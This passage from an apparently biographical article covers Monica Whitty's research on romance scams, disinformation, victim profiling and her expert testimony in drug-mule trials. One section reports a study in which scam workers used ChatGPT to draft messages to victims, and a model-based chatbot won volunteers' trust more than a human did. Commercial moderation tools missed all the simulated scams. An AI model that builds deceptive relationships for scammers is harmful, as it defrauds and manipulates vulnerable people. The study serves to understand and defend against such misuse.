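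Sorell and Whitty ask whether victims ever share responsibility for their losses. They consider victims who keep paying after many cancelled meetings, who fall for scams repeatedly, or who pay after the authorities have warned them. A warning seems to make victims more responsible, since they now have the facts. But it may increase their responsibility less if months of grooming have made it hard to believe.

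The question is harder when victims become money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts, because this harms other people too. Whitty and Buchanan report that some romance scam victims got involved in money laundering, sometimes knowingly. A victim who knows the money is stolen is also committing a crime, whereas one who thinks they are helping a fiancé with a business payment is still being deceived. If a bank or police force treats both alike, it will either punish people for being deceived or excuse people who knew the money was stolen.

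### Scammers with language models

The assumption that scammers write by hand is now out of date. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in "pig butchering" investment scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and many had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

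From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of the interviewees about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, and used it to translate or polish their own messages. None of the interviewees described a scam that ran without people. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to the models, and senior staff handled the final stage, when victims hand over large sums.

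Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win someone's trust by itself. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours' training, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that added typing errors and delays. The volunteers reported trusting the program more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed to the program's request and installed it, compared with 18% for the human's.

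Those percentages represent about ten and four people. The model and the human partners also recommended different apps, and the humans were not experienced criminals. The trial is good evidence that a model can keep up a convincing friendship for a week, but it doesn't measure how many people would hand over their savings. Newer models would probably do at least as well.

The researchers ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 simulated romance scam conversations, and none correctly identified the scam. The few messages the tools flagged were harmless. The tools check messages one at a time, and at this stage of a scam each message looks friendly.

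Language models also weaken the project's classifier, because they can easily correct the odd English that helped give scammers away. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues had thought scammers would find it hard to disguise their writing. The demographic clues may stay useful for longer, because a scammer who stops posing as a widowed officer or engineer may also attract fewer victims. The team released the code and suggested that dating sites could run it when people register. It is unclear whether any site has adopted it, and the classifier would now need retraining on recent profiles.

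## Return to Australia: Melbourne, UNSW and Monash

Whitty returned to Australia in 2018 to work at the University of Melbourne. In 2020 she moved to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where, according to Monash University, she founded and directed the Institute for Cyber Security (IFCYBER). She worked at UNSW's Canberra campus. The institute draws on cyber security staff from across the university, who numbered more than 130 when UNSW announced a later director, Mike Brennan.

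The date she joined Monash is less clear. She was still running IFCYBER in September 2021. By June 2023 she was head of Monash's Department of Software Systems and Cybersecurity, according to *Monash expert*, a notice the university sent to journalists that month. She may have moved by June 2022, when she wrote an article on cyber security in the Pacific with Carsten Rudolph and James Boorman. Both are now her colleagues at Monash, but academics often write with people at other universities.

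Whitty is probably no longer head of the department. Her staff profile still gives her that title, but in June 2026 Monash University's *Leadership team* page listed Aamir Cheema as head. The leadership page looks more up to date because it names an interim dean, whereas Monash University's *Monash cyberpsychology researcher honoured with Lifetime Achievement Award*, from 2025, quotes his predecessor. The 2025 announcement describes Whitty only as Professor of Human Factors in Cybersecurity, which is the safest description of her present role.

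### Disinformation that is partly true

At UNSW, Whitty began to study deception with political aims. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while people who spread misinformation may believe it. In September 2021, UNSW's *IFCYBER project receives Department of Defence Australian Research Council grant* announced A$520,000 for the project Enhanced Disinformation Detection. Whitty led it, with Stephen Doherty of UNSW and Richard Sinnott of the University of Melbourne. The project ran until the end of 2025, by which time she was at Monash.

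Much research on detecting fake news sorts items into true and false. Whitty said this division "may be unhelpful" because deception takes many forms, such as white lies. Disinformation can also mix truth with lies, which may make it more believable. The team therefore wanted to know how disinformation differs from authentic information and what makes some of it more likely to be believed and shared. Whitty thought believable disinformation should worry people more than the rest.

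She has a good point. Someone might quote a real statistic in a post and draw a false conclusion from it, and neither "true" nor "false" describes that post well. But with finer categories, people sorting posts will probably agree less often about how misleading each one is, so software trained on their judgements would have less reliable examples.

In *How the Voice Lost Its Voice*, a study from the project, Whitty compared the language of mis/disinformation with that of genuine information in Facebook posts about the Indigenous Voice to Parliament. The Voice was a proposed body to advise on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and about 60% of voters rejected it in Australia's 2023 referendum. Whitty used dual processing theory, which holds that people think either quickly, relying on feelings and mental shortcuts, or slowly and carefully. Posts that encourage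 quick thinking may lead readers to accept claims they would have doubted on reflection.

Both kinds of post used persuasive language, but three techniques were more typical of the mis/disinformation. The first was anchoring, which gives people an initial figure or idea that pulls their later judgements towards it. The others were appeals to fear of losses that weren't real, and moral framing, which presents an issue as a matter of right and wrong.

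The result on losses partly follows from how the posts were grouped, since a post that warns of an untrue loss is unlikely to count as genuine information. The results on anchoring and moral framing are more informative. But the study examined what people wrote, not how readers reacted, so despite its title it can't show that these techniques changed anyone's vote. It also compares true posts with false ones, a division Whitty had said may be unhelpful.

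Two other papers use different theories. At a conference in Greece in July 2025, Whitty, Ruddy and Jamil presented a study of persuasive cues in true and fake news about the Voice. A paper by Whitty and Doherty, due in *Behaviour and Information Technology*, draws partly on information manipulation theory, which holds that people can deceive by leaving things out, changing the subject or being vague, as well as by stating falsehoods. This theory fits Whitty's original argument better than a simple comparison of true and false posts does.

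Monash University advertises a PhD project under Whitty's supervision, *Understanding and detecting mis/disinformation*. Its open questions include what features such material has, how it manipulates people and who is most likely to believe it.

### Matching the warning to the person

Whitty had been asking who falls victim to scams for more than a decade. In September 2025, she published *A systematic literature review of profiling victims of cyber scams* in the journal *Cogent Social Sciences*. A systematic review follows a set procedure to search for all the relevant studies, which makes it harder for an author to pick only those that suit their argument. She used the review to set up a framework for future research.

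In the book chapter *Profiling cyber scam victims*, Whitty (2026) argues that current measures don't do enough to reduce the number of people who fall for scams, and that one reason may be that everyone gets the same protection. She proposes "precision security", which would tailor protection to differences between people. The chapter sets out the theories behind earlier research and the traits that predicted victimhood, then offers a model for researchers to follow. She had only a few empirical studies to draw on.

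Her own results suggest how hard this will be. In her 2018 survey, 200 of 11,780 people, or 1.7%, had fallen for a romance scam. Suppose a questionnaire could pick out the tenth of the population most at risk, and that this tenth included 40% of the victims, four times as many as chance would give:

People flagged: 11,780 ÷ 10 = 1,178

Victims among them: 200 × 0.4 = 80

Share of flagged people who were victims: 80 ÷ 1,178 ≈ 7%

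The other 93% would get protection from a scam they had never fallen for. That is fine if the protection is an advertisement written for impulsive people, but it would be a nuisance if a bank delayed their payments. Precision security therefore looks more promising for advice than for restrictions.

Whitty's surveys measured victims' traits after the scam, so they can't rule out that the scam changed some of those traits. A study that tested people first and then followed them for several years could show which traits were there before the scam, although it would need many thousands of participants to include enough victims.

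Whitty also has doubts about existing campaigns. Monash University's *Human Factors in Cyber Security* advertises another PhD project with her, based on the view that awareness campaigns and training games often fail because they ignore how people behave and what makes them vulnerable. Suggested topics include a victim's "journey" through a scam and inoculation, which usually means showing people a weak or harmless example of a trick so that they recognise the real one.

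However, Whitty doesn't think the public should carry the whole burden. When Australia appointed its first national cyber security coordinator in June 2023, she said that organisations leave too much data protection to their customers, including the decision whether to use multi-factor authentication. She added that they often leave people "to fend for themselves" after criminals steal their data.

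### Evidence for accused couriers

According to Monash, Whitty has been an expert witness in more than 10 cases around the world, for fraud victims facing charges of drug trafficking or money laundering, and in sentencing. Instead of asking for money, some romance scammers persuade victims to carry a bag across a border without telling them it contains drugs. Defendants in the drug cases have usually been caught with the drugs, so the dispute is about what they knew.

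Maria Exposto, a woman from Sydney, flew from China to Malaysia in 2014 with 1.5 kg of methamphetamine in her bag. Trafficking that amount could carry the death penalty. She said she had been set up. In December 2017, while Whitty was still at Warwick, a judge acquitted Exposto, finding that an online boyfriend had tricked her and that she hadn't known about the drugs. Witness Directory, a listing site for expert witnesses, credits Whitty's testimony with helping to secure the acquittal.

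Whitty, who had interviewed Exposto, told the Australian television programme *A Current Affair* that Exposto clearly fitted the profile of a scam victim and was "quite naive". She also pointed out that Exposto had chosen to go through customs and present her bags for inspection, which a deliberate smuggler would not normally do.

The second point is much stronger, because it is hard to explain why Exposto would have walked up to a customs officer with the drugs if she knew about them. Whitty's research, by contrast, had not produced a profile that could reliably separate victims from other people, let alone from smugglers.

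The prosecution appealed, arguing that she had invented her defence and been wilfully blind, meaning she had deliberately avoided finding out what was in the bag. In May 2018, three appeal judges unanimously found her guilty and sentenced her to death by hanging. Malaysia's highest court, the Federal Court, overturned that verdict in November 2019 and freed her.

For *Drug mule for love* (2021), Whitty interviewed a romance scam victim arrested for drug trafficking, along with the woman's family and legal team. She also analysed the woman's emails and instant messages. She used grounded theory, in which a researcher builds categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis.

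This study is valuable because Whitty could read the messages the scammer wrote at the time, whereas for the Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model she had relied mainly on victims' memories. She found many of the same techniques and a variation on the earlier model's stages, which she called the "romance scammers' strategy model".

She also identified some new ones. The scammer deprived the woman of sleep and gave her "unconditional positive regard", a term from psychotherapy for accepting someone whatever they say or do. He also appealed to what romantic partners normally expect of each other. This could help explain why a victim agrees to carry a bag. Doing a small favour for a fiancé is ordinary, and refusing may feel like an accusation.

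Whitty suggests that courts could use the findings in similar cases. The findings can help a judge understand how someone might carry drugs without knowing it. But Whitty studied only one case and had no messages from couriers who knew what they were carrying. Those couriers may also have romantic partners who flatter and pressure them, so the presence of these techniques doesn't establish whether a defendant knew about the drugs.

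### Donna Nelson

This problem was central to a recent case in Japan. Monash announced in 2025 that Whitty was an expert witness for an Australian accused of drug smuggling there, but didn't name the defendant. The defendant was almost certainly Donna Nelson, an Aboriginal community leader from Perth, since *Aboriginal health leader Donna Nelson loses appeal over drug smuggling conviction* (Brennan, 2025) quotes Whitty's submission to Nelson's appeal.

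Nelson met a man called Kelly online in 2020. He said he was the Nigerian owner of a fashion business, and she hoped to marry him. They wrote to each other for about two years but never met, according to The Japan Times. In January 2023, he paid for her to travel to Japan through Laos, where he asked her to collect some dress samples from an acquaintance. Customs officers at Narita Airport, near Tokyo, found about 2 kg of methamphetamine under a false bottom in the suitcase, and Kelly never turned up.

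In December 2024, the Chiba District Court sentenced her to six years in prison and fined her 1 million yen, even though it accepted that she was the victim of an online romance scam, as the South China Morning Post's *Japanese court convicts Australian who says she was tricked into smuggling drugs* reported. Brennan writes that the court did not find that she had smuggled the drugs wilfully, but held that Kelly's story should have made her suspicious. It noted that she had not checked the bag or declared that it belonged to someone else. She had also given "business" as the reason for her trip because, Nelson said, she was too embarrassed to say that she was visiting a romantic partner.

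Whitty visited Nelson in prison twice in June 2025 and interviewed her for several hours from behind glass. SBS's *A Noongar grandmother has lost her appeal in a drug smuggling case* quotes Whitty as saying that the events fitted scammers' "normal modus operandi" of distracting victims, wearing them down and winning their trust. In her submission, Whitty called Nelson a "blind mule". She argued that saying Nelson should have found the request strange was hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once you know it happened.

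The court dismissed her evidence in July, on the first day of the appeal. On 25 September 2025, the Tokyo High Court upheld the conviction. The judge, Takeshi Irie, said Nelson had had time to think and realise something was wrong. The court also held that she must have had doubts about carrying someone else's bag into Japan.

Whitty's research supports part of her argument. Many of her earlier interviewees had noticed something odd, asked about it and accepted the scammer's explanation. A judge who already knows about the drugs may underestimate how easily that happens.

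But her evidence about what Nelson believed was weaker. Someone deceived about a marriage can still suspect that a suitcase contains something illegal. Whitty wrote that she did "not doubt" Nelson was unaware of any trafficking, but interviews nearly two and a half years after the arrest can't support that much certainty. Messages from before the trip, like those in *Drug mule for love*, would be better evidence.

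Nelson decided not to take the case to Japan's Supreme Court and instead sought a transfer to an Australian prison, Bunch reported in *Indigenous health leader ends fight against Japan drug smuggling bust* (2025). She arrived in Perth on 22 October 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Aussie grandma returns from Japan on prisoner transfer* (2026). Her conviction stands, and she is serving the rest of her sentence in Perth.

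### Fake voices, fake degrees and current projects

At Monash, Whitty has also worked with computer scientists on ways to check whether a voice or an identity is real. *Audio Deepfake Detection* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2025), which she wrote with three co-authors, surveys research on detecting artificial speech that imitates a human voice. Forgers can make such speech mainly with text-to-speech software, which reads written words in a chosen voice, or with voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another.

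Most detectors first turn the recording into a set of features, then use a classifier to decide from those features whether the speech is genuine. Engineers may design the features by hand, such as the sound's energy at each frequency over time, or let a neural network learn which features matter. Some newer systems do both steps in a single network.

Zhang and colleagues review these methods and the recordings researchers use to train and test them, but don't introduce their own detector. They also discuss problems beyond accuracy on a standard test, including privacy, fairness, whether a detector's decisions can be explained and how well it works on unfamiliar recordings. This last problem matters a great deal in practice because a forger can switch to a voice generator the detector wasn't trained on.

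Whitty and Hui Cui, her co-author on the survey, also wrote a 2025 paper with two colleagues on a digital identity system that uses anonymous credentials, which let people prove something about themselves without revealing everything else. The two are now working on ways to address fake degrees. Whitty leads the project, which Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade is funding until June 2027. The team, which includes her former co-author Garry Young, is developing an ethical framework for storing qualifications on a blockchain, a shared digital record that is difficult to alter.

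She has a smaller role in two projects that began in 2026. One, on cyber security for Indigenous communities, has funding from the Australian Research Council until February 2031. The other, on what cryptocurrencies could mean for Pacific countries, ends in February 2027. She led an earlier project, Building Resilience to Internal Cyber Disruption, which finished in June 2024 and was close in subject to her insider threat research in Britain.

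In 2025, Whitty won a lifetime achievement award for her work in cyberpsychology at CYPSY28, the field's annual international conference, according to Monash University. She also gave the opening keynote, on the psychology of cyberscams. IDCARE, a charity that helps victims of identity theft and cybercrime in Australia and New Zealand, hosted the conference. Whitty belongs to IDCARE's College of Experts and supervises students who work on real cases at the charity.

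Monash puts the research funding Whitty has won over her career at more than A$20 million in her profile and "more than $25 million" in the award announcement. Both can be true, and the lower figure may be older. Monash doesn't say whether either figure includes the full value of grants she shared, so it's unclear how much of the money was hers to spend. Her portion could be much smaller, since projects such as SuperIdentity divided their money among several universities.
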